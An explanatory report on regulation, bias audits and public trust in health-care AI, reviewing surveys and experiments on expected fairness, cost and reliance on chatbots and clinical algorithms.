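The European Union's AI Act sets stricter requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including a duty on providers to look for and correct bias. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* includes access to essential services among the listed fields. Pricing health insurance and triaging emergency patients are also on the list. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

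| | Hospital risk score | Insurer's coverage decision | General chatbot used at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 | Covered if the hospital receives federal health funding | Covered if the insurer receives it | Not covered unless the company receives it |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Mostly exempt | Mostly exempt or counted as compliant | Exempt if not intended for important decisions and its terms forbid that use |
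| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Depends on who uses it and whether it is a medical device | Pricing of health insurance is covered; other decisions depend on their purpose | Usually not covered unless intended for a listed or medical purpose |

A patient who asks ChatGPT about chest pain at home therefore has little protection under these rules against unequal advice. If a hospital that receives federal funding puts the same model into its own app, Section 1557 applies to the hospital, which must generally also make the app accessible to disabled people. Other laws, such as consumer protection and product liability laws, may still apply to chatbot makers.

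### Whether to require bias audits

The risk score's bias is a good argument for compulsory audits. Patients could not have discovered it, since those the program overlooked may never have known the program existed. Doctors did not correct it, and the manufacturer learned its extent from outside researchers with unusually good access to the data. Yet the repair mostly meant changing what the score predicted. Supporters of Colorado's new law, quoted in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, argue that people who lose health care deserve to know the criteria and correct mistakes. Those rights help with an error in one person's file, but an explanation of a single decision cannot show that software refuses one group more often than another. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark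 AI Law* (2026), by an American privacy organisation, criticises the removal of testing requirements from the original law.

Opponents point to the cost of compliance. Goodwin reports that worries about overregulation led to the committee whose recommendations became Colorado's new law. The EU attributed its delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. A small clinic that buys its software may also lack the data or staff to audit it. Audits are not always necessary to get a problem fixed, since the manufacturer in Obermeyer and colleagues' study cooperated without a legal order, though they caution that other companies may not.

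A badly designed audit could also do harm by certifying a biased system. The original risk score would have passed a test of whether it predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. The law would have to require audits to compare a system's results with patients' actual needs, which means collecting data on race or disability that some patients would rather not give. The EU's 2026 regulation lets developers and users of AI process such data under strict safeguards to find and correct bias, but it does not require them to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk category.

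The case for mandatory audits is stronger for allocation software than for general chatbots. A risk score or coverage program makes the same kind of decision about thousands of people, and the organisation that uses it already holds many of the records an auditor needs. The developer or a large health system could carry out the audit once and share the results with small clinics, which would reduce the cost. A chatbot's advice varies with the wording of the question and changes when the company updates the model, so an annual certificate could soon be out of date. Regulators would need to repeatedly test the version that patients are using and decide which differences in advice count as discrimination.

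## Measuring what people expect of fairness and cost, and whom they trust

Few patients will read a bias audit, so they decide whether to rely on AI based on what they expect of it and how doctors, hospitals and insurers have treated them. Surveys can measure both, but the results depend on whose AI the question is about. For example, someone may distrust a hospital's risk score and still ask a chatbot about a rash.

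### Expected access and cost

In June and July 2023, researchers asked a representative sample of 2,039 American adults what they expected AI to do for their health care. *Expectations of healthcare AI and the role of trust* (2025) reports that 30% expected it to improve their access to care, 19% to make care more affordable, and 20% to improve their relationship with their doctor. It makes sense that more people expected better access than lower costs, since a patient can get an appointment sooner and still face the same bill.

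People who trusted their providers and the health system expected more from AI, even after the researchers controlled for demographics and general attitudes to technology. If people distrust the system partly because it has served them badly, those who would benefit most from better access may expect less from AI than others do.

No later national survey appears to have repeated the questions about access and affordability, so newer data can show only whether general opinion has changed. HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026) describes a poll for Ohio State University's Wexner Medical Center in which 42% of Americans were open to AI in their care, down from 52% in 2024. The share who thought AI could make care more efficient fell from 64% to 55%. Ravi Tripathi of the medical centre attributes the decline to the usual hype cycle of a new technology. But NORC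 found that the use of AI for health information had jumped within a year, so Americans seem to be growing warier of AI in the clinic while using it more at home.

### Whether AI would ease or worsen racial bias

In *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI*, Tyson, Pasquini and colleagues (2023) report a December 2022 Pew survey of 11,004 adults. In the survey, 70% of adults said unfair treatment based on race or ethnicity was a major or minor problem in medicine. Pew asked this group what would happen to the problem if medicine used AI more for tasks such as diagnosis, and 51% expected it to get better, 15% expected it to get worse and 33% expected no change.

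Among people who saw a problem, Black adults were less hopeful than White adults. But a far larger share of Black adults saw a problem, so the comparison changes when the percentages cover everyone in each group. The last two columns below show those percentages, calculated by multiplying the published figures.

| Group | See racial bias as a problem | Of these, expect AI to ease it | Of these, expect AI to worsen it | Share of whole group: ease | Share of whole group: worsen |
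|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 64% | 54% | 12% | 35% | 8% |
| Black | 89% | 40% | 25% | 36% | 22% |
| Hispanic | 76% | 50% | 19% | 38% | 14% |
| Asian (English speakers) | 81% | 58% | 15% | 47% | 12% |

Black and White adults were about equally likely to say that AI would ease racial bias, but Black adults were nearly three times as likely to say it would make the bias worse. Even so, similar shares of Black adults (38%) and White adults (37%) would have been comfortable with a provider who relied on AI in their own care.

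Of those who expected improvement, 36% said AI is more neutral and consistent than people, and another 28% said it is not biased towards a patient's characteristics, for example because it cannot see race. The second belief is doubtful for current assistants, which may read a patient's records. Wong's audit found that they can also respond to a postcode. Among those who expected AI to make bias worse, 28% said it reflects the bias of people or of its training data.

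Pew's published results from June 2026 do not include the question, so the best figures on it are four years old. They date from the month after ChatGPT's launch, when few people could have used a chatbot for health. They also concern AI that doctors use, and someone can expect AI to reduce bias without thinking it is fair.

### Trust in a health system's use of AI

In the 2023 survey, 65.8% of respondents had low trust in their own health system to use AI responsibly, and 57.7% had low trust in it to make sure an AI tool would not harm them (Nong and Platt, 2025, *Patients’ Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*).

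People who had experienced discrimination while seeking care were less likely to trust their health system to use AI responsibly, with an odds ratio of 0.66. In the whole sample, 34% trusted their health system on this. If the share were the same among people who had not experienced discrimination, about 26% of otherwise similar people who had experienced it would trust their health system, with a margin of error from 20% to 32%. The 34% is only an illustration, because the sample includes people who had experienced discrimination. For protection from harm, the odds ratio was 0.57, and the same calculation gives 29% trust, compared with 42%.

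General trust in the health system had a much stronger association, with an odds ratio of 4.29. If 20% of people with low general trust believed that their system would use AI responsibly, about 52% of people with high general trust would. Nong and Platt adjusted the figure for discrimination for general trust, but discrimination probably lowers general trust too. If so, the full difference between people who have and have not experienced discrimination is larger than eight points.

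Respondents' race mattered less than their experiences. Among people with similar experiences and general trust, Black respondents were no less likely than White ones to trust their health system's use of AI, and somewhat more likely to expect protection from harm. Health literacy and knowledge of AI were not significantly associated with trust, though the survey tested knowledge of AI with a single true-or-false question. A campaign to explain the technology might therefore do little to increase trust among people whose doubts are about the hospital.

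### Trust in chatbots

In KFF's March 2026 poll, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. For mental health, the figures were 62% of users and 16% of non-users. Weighted by the number of users, these figures mean that about 33% of all adults trust AI on health and 23% trust it on mental health. More than half of the adults who trust it on mental health had not asked AI about their own in the past year, so trust alone does not lead people to use it.

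KFF's report does not break down trust by race. Black adults' higher use of AI for mental health does not show that they trust it more, since people may also use it because no therapist has an available appointment.

Gallup found much less trust than KFF did. Among people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, Raynes and Maese report that 33% trusted the information, 34% distrusted it and 33% did neither. Only 4% strongly trusted it. The middle option may explain most of the difference from KFF's 69%, because if everyone who chose it had said "a fair amount", Gallup's figure would have been 66%. Many users apparently have no firm opinion, and whether a poll counts them as trusting depends on the answers it offers.

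It is harder to tell whether trust in chatbots has changed. In KFF's June 2024 poll, 56% of people who used or interacted with AI were not confident that health information from chatbots was accurate. The 69% from 2026 covers only people who had chosen to ask AI about their health, so the apparent reversal may not reflect a change in trust. Chatbots also compete with established sources of health information. In an October 2025 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that Americans were more likely to have confidence in health information from providers and major health websites than from other sources. Half of adults found it at least somewhat difficult to judge whether health information was accurate.

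NORC's follow-up survey found slightly higher trust among people without regular access to care. These people may find the answers more useful because they have fewer alternatives. They may also have fewer chances to discover that an answer was wrong, since no doctor contradicts it.

### Why people who distrust a hospital's AI may use a chatbot

Nong and Platt's result suggests that bad treatment lowers trust in AI, while Gallup found that 21% of recent users had turned to AI because a provider had dismissed or ignored them. Both findings can be true. Even if most people who have experienced discrimination avoid AI, a minority who use chatbots could account for Gallup's 21%. If feeling dismissed is just as common among non-users, it may not make people more likely to use AI overall, although it was clearly a reason for some.

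One explanation for the difference is that the questions concern different parties. Nong and Platt asked about a health system, which may be the one that treated the patient badly, while a chatbot belongs to somebody else. Godinho Nascimento, Abdulkarim and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care*, reviewed 41 papers and found that people's trust extended beyond the algorithm to the providers, developers and institutions behind it. Some of the papers also measured related ideas, such as confidence, which makes their results hard to compare.

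Workshops with Black adults in the south-eastern United States support this explanation. In June and July 2024, Parker, Vardoulakis and Harrington (2026, *Promise or Peril?*) showed 18 people, in small groups, videos of a mental health chatbot and of software that estimates pain from a patient's face. Participants saw value in AI as a second opinion that could bring some fairness into an unjust system, which the researchers describe as "armor" against biased care. But participants also thought bias in health AI was inevitable, and they worried about having to trust providers to use it equitably. A patient with these views could sensibly check a doctor's advice with a chatbot and still object when the doctor uses AI to judge her pain.

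The workshops show that people can hold both views at once, but they don't show how many people do. Parker and colleagues work for Google and recruited from its pool of research volunteers. They accepted only people interested in racial equity in health who also knew something about AI or had experience in health care. The participants were more enthusiastic about AI than a national sample.

Patients who mistrust doctors may not see AI as a fairer alternative. Parker and colleagues cite a study by Lee and Rich in which Black participants who mistrusted doctors and nurses considered health AI just as untrustworthy and unfair. Godinho Nascimento and colleagues define mistrust as a general belief that the health system does not act in a person's interest, and distrust as a narrower apprehension that often follows bad personal or family experiences. By these definitions, someone who distrusts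 one hospital could still trust an outside chatbot, while someone who mistrusts medicine in general may reject both.

Another possibility is that people use chatbots without trusting them because they need help and have nowhere else to go. Gallup found that a third of recent users distrusted the information. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, found that trust did not significantly predict how often people without a college degree used them, but seeing practical benefits, such as help at any hour, did. NORC's result fits this explanation less well, because people who turned to chatbots purely out of need would have no reason to trust them more than others do, though the difference NORC found was slight.

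The evidence best supports a mixture of these explanations, in which people judge the hospital and the chatbot separately and some use the chatbot despite their doubts. No survey here tests this directly. To do so, researchers would have to ask the same people whether they had experienced discrimination, how much they trusted their hospital's AI and an independent chatbot, and which they had used. If people trust a chatbot because it is outside the health system, those who have experienced discrimination should trust an independent chatbot more than the same chatbot in the hospital's app. If people use the chatbot out of need, they should use it most when they have no other source of care, however little they trust it.

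### Questions about outcome, procedure and respect

People can think a decision is fair because of its result, how someone reached it, or how that person treated them. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) also lists informational fairness, which means people feel they know enough about how a decision was made. Existing surveys cover these four kinds of fairness unevenly.

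| Kind of fairness | What the question asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Would more use of AI make racial bias in medicine better or worse? | 51% of those who saw a problem said better (Tyson and colleagues) |
| Procedure | Would you like more say over whether AI is used in your care? | 63% would (Pew Research Center, June 2026) |
| Information | How important is it that a provider tells you about using AI? | 72% said extremely or very (Pew Research Center, June 2026) |
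| Respect | Does the chatbot make prejudiced assumptions about your culture, gender or sexual orientation? | One part of a longer scale (Amat-Lefort and colleagues) |

Questions about disclosure and control are a poor guide to whether people expect discrimination. In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, 86% of White adults and 64% of Black adults wanted to know if AI helped make a diagnosis. White adults were also more likely to feel they had little or no say over providers' use of AI (60% versus 43%). If these answers reflected expected discrimination, they would imply that White adults expect more of it, contrary to the 2022 figures on racial bias. People may want to know about AI because they expect to be able to object, or because they want to check its accuracy.

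People also care least about being told that AI is used where they might not notice unfairness. A third of adults saw no need for a provider to tell them that AI schedules appointments, compared with 10% for diagnosis. Yet in the study by Samorani and colleagues, a scheduling program made Black patients wait longer.

Interviews can reveal concerns that a fixed questionnaire leaves out. For *Where is this coming from?*, Balloli, Erickson and colleagues (2026) held four online focus groups about information for the peripartum period, which runs from before pregnancy until after the birth. The 24 participants included 11 people who were pregnant or had recently given birth, as well as clinicians, doulas and other health workers. They discussed a proposed AI tool that would answer common questions.

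The groups disagreed about what makes information credible, but all wanted to see how the tool worked and to have some recourse when it failed. Balloli and colleagues conclude that trustworthiness must be "inspectable and not asserted". On this view, patients should be able to find out which experts approved the answers and how to report a harmful one, rather than just see a label saying that experts approved them. Participants also wanted the tool to fit in with existing care without shifting work onto patients or staff. These are claims about what would deserve trust, and the focus groups do not show whether such features would make anyone trust the tool more. All the participants lived within 100 miles of one Michigan hospital.

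Answers about fairness also depend on when people are asked. Rasel and colleagues describe an experiment that compared five ways of explaining an algorithm's decision. The explanations generally improved understanding, but people's judgements of fairness depended more on whether the decision was favourable. A patient who was just given an appointment may therefore rate the assistant as fair, while one sent to a pharmacist may not, even if both got the right advice. To measure expected fairness, researchers have to ask before people use the tool. Afterwards, they should compare only people who got similar results.

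Wording can also change what an average means. *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (Westerbeek, de León and van Weert, 2026) asked 3,915 people in the Netherlands whether more automated decision-making in health care "will be fairer". The average answer was 3.10 on a scale from 1 to 7, below the midpoint of 4. The researchers take this to mean that people were unlikely to see automated decisions as fair. But someone who thinks doctors and computers are equally fair should also disagree that computers will be fairer. The question also doesn't specify who would be treated more fairly.

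A better questionnaire about a single assistant would name the product and the organisation behind it, and have separate questions about results, procedure and respect. One question could be, "Would this assistant give you advice as good as it gives other people with the same symptoms?" The questionnaire should also separate the price of the assistant from the price of the care it recommends, since a free chatbot can send someone to an expensive emergency department. It should include people who refuse to use the assistant, because their expectations may be why they refuse.

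### What the structural equation models found

A structural equation model is a set of regressions that researchers estimate together. They first combine several survey questions into one score for a belief that no single question measures well, such as perceived bias. They then draw arrows to show which beliefs they think influence others, and estimate the strength of each arrow from how the answers vary together. A standardised coefficient of −0.3 on an arrow means that people who score one standard deviation higher on the first belief score 0.3 standard deviations lower on the second, if they score the same on the other beliefs with arrows to it.

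Amat-Lefort and colleagues surveyed people in seven Western countries in November 2025 and analysed the 1,343 who used chatbots for emotional support. Their questions on perceived bias covered whether the chatbot made prejudiced assumptions about the user, pushed a single view of well-being, and admitted its limits. They dropped three of the bias questions because the answers did not fit well with the rest.

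People who perceived more bias trusted the chatbot slightly less (−0.111) and saw fewer benefits in it (−0.297). Both trust (0.348) and benefits (0.476) predicted how often people used it. Multiplying along each route gives the indirect association between perceived bias and use:

| Route | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Through trust | −0.111 × 0.348 | −0.039 |
| Through perceived benefits | −0.297 × 0.476 | −0.141 |
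| **Total** | | **−0.180** |

In this model, people who think a chatbot is biased use it less mainly because they find it less helpful, and secondarily because they trust it less. Perceived benefits account for nearly four-fifths of the association between perceived bias and use. Privacy was the strongest predictor of trust, at 0.486, but people's answers about the two overlapped so much that the researchers warn the boundary between them may be "somewhat porous".

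The averages combine countries with very different results. Perceived bias significantly lowered trust only in Italy and Spain. In the other five countries, including the United Kingdom and the United States, it had almost no association with trust. The researchers suggest cultural reasons for these differences but did not test them.

Trust did not significantly predict use among people aged 45 and over, people without a degree, or people who ranked themselves low on a social status ladder. The result for social status is tentative because it is based on 190 people and does not hold after correction for multiple comparisons. If the pattern is real, a company could not assume that its poorer users trust its chatbot.

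Amat-Lefort and colleagues analysed only people who already used chatbots in this way, about 29% of the valid responses. Anyone who expected prejudice and stayed away is missing from the model, so it may understate how much expected unfairness deters people. It also measures how users see a chatbot after trying it, not what they expected beforehand.

Westerbeek and colleagues avoided this problem by surveying a representative panel of Dutch households, most of whom rarely or never used chatbots for health. The strongest predictor of expecting automated decisions to be fairer was confidence that physicians can tell AI-generated content from human content, with a coefficient of 0.115. In the original units, people who were 1.55 points more confident on a seven-point scale rated fairness about 0.17 points higher. The coefficients were 0.083 for using chatbots for health and 0.081 for familiarity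 with AI.

The researchers conclude that trust in professionals drives perceived fairness more than trust in the technology does. Their data only weakly support this, because the associations are small and the question about physicians measures belief in a specific skill. Still, the result fits the American finding that people who trust their providers expect more from AI.

### Why correlations cannot show direction

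If a survey finds that people who expect an assistant to be fair also trust it, there are several possible explanations. Expected fairness may increase trust, or people who already trust a company may assume that it is fair. Past discrimination may also lower both, in which case changing what people expect of the assistant might not change their trust. In a simple regression with standardised scores, the coefficient is the same whether fairness predicts trust or trust predicts fairness, so it cannot show which one influences the other. Larger models have the same problem, because researchers choose which variables influence which, and a different arrangement may fit the same answers equally well.

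KFF's figures fit two explanations. If using AI for health changes people's minds, it might raise the share who trust it from 18% to 69%. If use changes nobody's mind, the difference would instead arise because people who already trust AI are more likely to use it, with 61% of them having used it for physical health, compared with 13% of those who do not trust it. A company that believed the first explanation would offer free trials, while one that believed the second would first try to address people's doubts. People who tried a chatbot, disliked it and stopped more than a year ago would also count as non-users, which would widen the difference in trust between users and non-users.

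Westerbeek and colleagues used the first of six planned rounds of their survey. Asking the same people again in later rounds could show whether they come to expect more fairness before they use chatbots more, or whether use comes first. Something else could still change both expectations and use, such as a news story about a biased hospital program or a patient's move to a better doctor. To rule that out, researchers have to change people's expectations in an experiment and measure whether their trust changes too.

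## Testing whether expected fairness changes trust, and whether the trust is deserved

Surveys can't show whether expected fairness raises trust, trust raises expected fairness, or past treatment shapes both. Several teams have run experiments that give randomly chosen participants information about fairness or cost, but some of these changed participants' opinions of doctors more than their opinions of AI.

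### Reminding people that humans are biased

Lehigh University's *To Get Patients to Accept Medical AI, Remind Them of Human Biases* describes six studies of nearly 1,900 participants, which Rebecca Wang and three colleagues published in 2024. In a pilot, people thought human providers were more biased than AI. Four experiments then tested whether thinking about bias changed people's choices. Wang explains the designs in Lehigh Business' *Rebecca Wang on Overcoming AI Resistance in Health Care* (2024). In two of the experiments, one group first saw an infographic about common errors of judgement, such as favouring evidence that fits what one already believes. In the other two, one group thought about age or gender bias they might have experienced. Participants then chose between a human and an AI recommendation, or between an experienced nurse and a less experienced nurse with an AI assistant.

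In all four experiments, people who had thought about bias were more open to AI, but participants still generally preferred human care. One participant wrote, "I would rather die from human error than a bug or glitch." Neither account gives the size of the effect.

The last study was designed to find the reason. People who had thought about bias gave AI a higher score for "integrity", which combines how fair and how trustworthy they think AI is compared with a human. Because the score combines the two beliefs, it cannot show whether one changed the other. The score also rates AI relative to humans, so it could rise if people thought less of humans, even if they thought no better of AI.

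An earlier set of four experiments does report effect sizes. In *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*, Bigman, Yam and colleagues (2021) asked people to imagine being severely short of breath during the COVID-19 pandemic. They could go to a hospital where a doctor decided who got priority or one where an algorithm did. Half of the participants first read about unequal COVID-19 infections or deaths. Participants in the first three experiments rated their preference from 1 (definitely the doctor) to 5 (definitely the algorithm), and those in the last chose one hospital.

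| Experiment (2020) | People analysed | Not told about inequality | Told about inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, May | 1,060 | 2.04 | 2.77 |
| Singapore, June | 416 | 1.96 | 2.41 |
| United States, June | 483 | 2.03 | 2.39 |
| United States, November | 860 | 18.8% chose the algorithm | 26.0% chose the algorithm |

Even after reading about inequality, most people preferred the doctor. In the May experiment, the effect was much larger for Black participants, whose average rose from 2.02 to 3.09, than for White participants, whose average rose from 2.06 to 2.40. The difference was in the same direction in the two later American experiments, but it could have been due to chance.

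These results are weaker than they appear in the table. The researchers left out people who failed to recall whether the text had mentioned inequality, and these people may differ from the rest. With everyone included, the effects in the last two experiments were no longer statistically significant (p = 0.086 and 0.073).

Also, the Singapore text was about migrant workers catching the virus in crowded dormitories. It didn't mention doctors or give readers a reason to think that an algorithm would allocate ventilators more fairly. Perhaps reading about inequality of any kind makes people look for an alternative to whoever is in charge. *External attribution to economic inequality increases algorithm preference* (Wu, 2025) reports a similar result from seven small experiments, including one about health care. People who blamed inequality on outside causes were more likely to prefer algorithms.

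In Bigman and colleagues' June experiment in the United States, Black participants who had read about inequality were less inclined to say that patients should defer to doctors, and this partly explained their greater interest in the algorithm. Trust in physicians, measured separately, did not explain that interest.

### Telling people that the AI is fair

A clinic is more likely to make a claim about its own software than to teach patients about human bias. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, tested such a claim in early 2021. They asked 2,675 American adults, oversampling Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American people, to imagine they might have leukaemia or sleep apnoea. Respondents chose between a specialist doctor and a clinic where AI did the whole analysis. The researchers randomly varied eight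 details of the scenario.

One version said that human physicians can be biased by racial stereotypes but that the AI had been "carefully designed and tested" to be unbiased. This had no significant effect on choice (odds ratio 1.10). If 47% of people would otherwise choose the AI clinic, the share would rise to about 49%, with a margin of error from roughly 45% to 54%. Telling people that studies had proved the AI more accurate than specialists would raise the share to about 57% (odds ratio 1.48). People were also more likely to choose the AI clinic if they were promised that a trained counsellor would listen to them (1.27) or if their own doctor recommended it (1.25).

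The claim about racial bias did not significantly affect Black respondents either (1.17), though the estimate for a single group is imprecise. Black respondents chose the AI clinic less often than White respondents only when the researchers adjusted for trust in providers, hospitals and AI companies. Black respondents were more likely than White respondents to trust AI companies (57% versus 49%), so their lower uptake does not reflect a simple lack of trust in those companies.

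This result conflicts with the experiments on human bias, because the claim also reminded people that doctors can be biased. The last experiment by Bigman and colleagues implies an odds ratio of about 1.5, which is outside the margin of error in Robertson and colleagues' study. The tasks differed, which may explain the conflict. People deciding who should get a scarce ventilator may care most about impartiality, while people who want a diagnosis care most about accuracy. A single sentence in a long story is also easier to overlook than a whole passage about unequal deaths. Robertson and colleagues did not report whether respondents believed the claim. If they didn't, it didn't change their expectations, and the experiment is weak evidence about whether expected fairness affects trust.

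In another method, conjoint analysis, people choose repeatedly between invented systems that differ in several features, and researchers calculate how much each feature influenced the choices. Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, had 596 people in Singapore choose between hospital AI systems. Whether a system "has been tested for discrimination" accounted for 15.9% of the total influence. Who was responsible for the decision (31.5%) and whether anyone could explain it (27.7%) mattered more. An earlier Danish survey found the same order. Quality accounted for about 9%.

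By contrast, accuracy mattered more than any other feature in a December 2024 survey of 3,000 American adults, according to the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*. The difference probably comes partly from the options respondents were given, because a feature's importance in a conjoint analysis depends on how far apart its best and worst versions are. In Singapore, every system was at least as good as a doctor, so respondents never had to consider one that made more mistakes.

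The options also help explain why testing for discrimination mattered in Singapore but a claim of fairness did not in Robertson and colleagues' study. People in Singapore could reject a system described as untested, while the Americans who did not see the fairness claim read nothing about bias. Telling people that a system is untested may put them off more than a promise of fairness attracts them. The Singapore respondents did not learn whether the tested systems had passed.

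In the American conjoint survey, people were more likely to trust and choose AI if its developers had used representative data, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI*. This is some evidence that information related to fairness can raise trust, but people may also have taken representative data as a sign of accuracy. Tong and colleagues gave participants unequal accuracy figures for two racial groups, which is closer to an audit result, but asked only how fair each system was, not whether they would rely on it.

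### What cost does to support

In *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) asked 3,030 people in Germany about AI in a city hospital. Each person read one description of AI for diagnosis and one for planning treatment. The researchers randomly varied the AI's autonomy, cost, reliability and transparency, which gave 54 possible descriptions. The table shows the effects on support for AI in diagnosis, measured on a seven-point scale.

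| Change in the description | Change in support |
|---|---|
| Costs double over ten years, instead of staying the same | −0.47 |
| Costs halve | −0.07 (could be chance) |
| AI is wrong more often than doctors, instead of equally often | −0.78 |
| AI is wrong less often | +0.70 |
| AI decides alone, instead of working with doctors | −0.41 |
| Doctors cannot trace its reasoning and nobody monitors it, instead of both | −0.86 |

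People objected to higher costs but gave no extra support for savings. Cost explained at most 1.5% of the variation in answers, compared with up to 10.5% for reliability. People who rated their own health as worse than average objected less to higher costs, perhaps because they had more to gain from treatment.

Doubling the cost also made people think the AI was riskier for patients (by 0.28 points) and less likely to give them a personalised diagnosis (by 0.27), though the cost gave them no information about either. Kühne and colleagues conclude that people form a general attitude to medical AI rather than judging each quality separately. If so, a patient who likes an assistant for reasons unrelated to fairness might also assume it is fair. The researchers did not ask about fairness, so they could not test this.

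The costs in this experiment were the hospital's. Nearly everyone in Germany has health insurance and pays for it according to income, so a respondent could worry about public spending without fearing a bill. Robertson and colleagues told their respondents that both clinics would cost them the same. Neither experiment shows whether patients trust an assistant more when they can afford it. A company could test this by offering the same assistant at randomly chosen prices and asking people how much they trust it before they use it. The result is hard to predict because some people may wonder how a free assistant makes money.

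### Fear of being judged

Some people may expect a machine to be fairer because it will not disapprove of them. If this expectation makes them more honest about drinking or sex, they could get better care. *Virtual Assistants are Unlikely to Reduce Patient Non-Disclosure* (Jorgenson, Ozkes and colleagues, 2024) tested this in four surveys, three of them with students at the University of Cincinnati.

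The first survey confirmed that students were least comfortable telling a doctor about sensitive matters such as sexual behaviour and drug use. In the second, 77 students preferred a doctor to a virtual assistant for collecting every part of their medical history except these sensitive matters, where they had no clear preference. In the third, 144 students expected to be slightly less truthful with the assistant overall and somewhat more truthful with it about sexual health, but the difference for sexual health could have been due to chance.

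An earlier experiment by Lucas and colleagues was more favourable. A virtual interviewer asked people about their symptoms, and those who believed it was fully automatic were less afraid to disclose things than those who believed a person was controlling it. Jorgenson and colleagues point out that the difference in fear was only about two points on a scale from 12 to 60, and that an unseen person behind a cartoon face may be more awkward to talk to than an ordinary nurse. But Lucas and colleagues' participants actually talked to the interviewer, while the students only imagined doing so.

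Jorgenson and colleagues suggest they got these results because an assistant that collects a medical history passes it to the doctor, so the patient faces the same judgement a little later. This would not apply to someone who asks a general chatbot about a rash and tells nobody else, so the surveys don't contradict Gallup's finding that embarrassment leads some people to use AI.

In the fourth survey, 300 American adults read about a nurse or a virtual assistant who suspected that a patient was suicidal, abused or infectious and reported it. They associated the assistant more than the nurse with the words "fair" and "impartial", but rated the same action about one point less ethical on a seven-point scale when the assistant took it. They also wanted a nurse to replace the assistant.

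### Which explanation the experiments support

| Explanation | What an experiment has to change | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fairness raises trust | Beliefs about the AI's fairness | A claim that AI was unbiased did not significantly change choices (Robertson and colleagues) |
| Trust raises expected fairness | Trust, by a route unrelated to fairness | Higher costs made AI seem riskier, but nobody asked about fairness (Kühne and colleagues) |
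| Past treatment shapes both | How people were treated, or how much they think about it | Thinking about bias raised a combined score for fairness and trust (Lehigh University) |

None of these experiments settles the question, but the best current interpretation is that people can expect AI to be fair without wanting to rely on it. In *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare*, respondents thought human professionals were more likely than AI to make culturally biased decisions, but still strongly preferred humans to make medical decisions. Fairness seems to matter more when people are thinking about how doctors have failed them or others.

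In experiments, reminders of past bias made people more open to AI, but in a survey, Nong and Platt found that people who had experienced discrimination had less trust in their health system's use of AI. Both can be true because the experiments compared AI with a human, while the survey measured trust in an institution. A few minutes of recalling bad treatment may also have a different effect from a lifetime of it, which researchers cannot randomly assign.

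In a better experiment, researchers would randomly assign people to see a real audit result, a promise of fairness or no information about fairness. They would then ask people whether they expect fair treatment, followed by whether they would rely on the assistant. If the audit changed expectations but not trust, low expectations of fairness would not be what keeps people from trusting the assistant. To test whether trust also affects expectations of fairness, the researchers could give another group proof that the assistant is accurate and see whether that group expects fairer treatment. They should recruit enough people who have experienced discrimination to compare their responses with everyone else's.

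### Trust, reliance and being right to rely

Almost all of these experiments measured what people said about an imaginary situation. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a definition of reliance as behaviour that follows from a system's advice. Someone can say she distrusts a chatbot and still follow its advice to stay at home.

Trust and reliance are good only when the AI deserves them. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 people rated medical answers but could not effectively tell which came from doctors and which from AI. They rated AI answers that physicians had judged inaccurate about as highly as doctors' answers. Medical training does not remove the problem. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that a biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and that explanations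 showing the model was using irrelevant information did not restore their accuracy.

To test whether trust is warranted, an evaluator needs to know how people respond to both right and wrong advice. Participants read an invented case and decide whether to seek care that day. They then see the assistant's advice and decide again. The first decision shows whether they relied on the advice or had already reached the same answer. The wrong advice should come from the assistant's real mistakes, since invented mistakes may be easier to spot. Nobody should receive wrong advice about their own symptoms, and the evaluator should correct it at the end.

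Suppose two groups give these hypothetical results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the advice when it is right | 80% | 60% |
| Act on the advice when it is wrong | 30% | 50% |
| Share of advice that is right | 90% | 80% |
| Right decisions per 100 cases | 79 | 58 |
| Cases in which wrong advice misleads them | 3 | 10 |

For group A, the advice is right in 90 cases and wrong in 10. People follow it in 72 of the 90 and reject it in 7 of the 10, so they make 79 right decisions. People in group B get more bad advice and are much worse at telling good advice from bad. An evaluator who looked only at overall reliance would see no difference between the groups, because in a test with equal amounts of right and wrong advice, both would follow 55% of it.

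A campaign to increase confidence might raise group B's reliance on both right and wrong advice by 20 percentage points. Right decisions would rise from 58 to 70, but the number of people misled would also rise, from 10 to 14. If those four extra people stayed at home with heart attacks, the campaign could do more harm than good. Teaching group B to follow good advice and spot mistakes as often as group A does would produce 78 right decisions and mislead only 6 people. Making the advice as accurate for group B as for group A, with no change in reliance, would raise right decisions only from 58 to 59 but would halve the number of people misled, from 10 to 5.

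The evaluator should also compare these results with what each group decides without the assistant. If people in group B would make 65 right decisions on their own, they would have good reason not to rely on the assistant.

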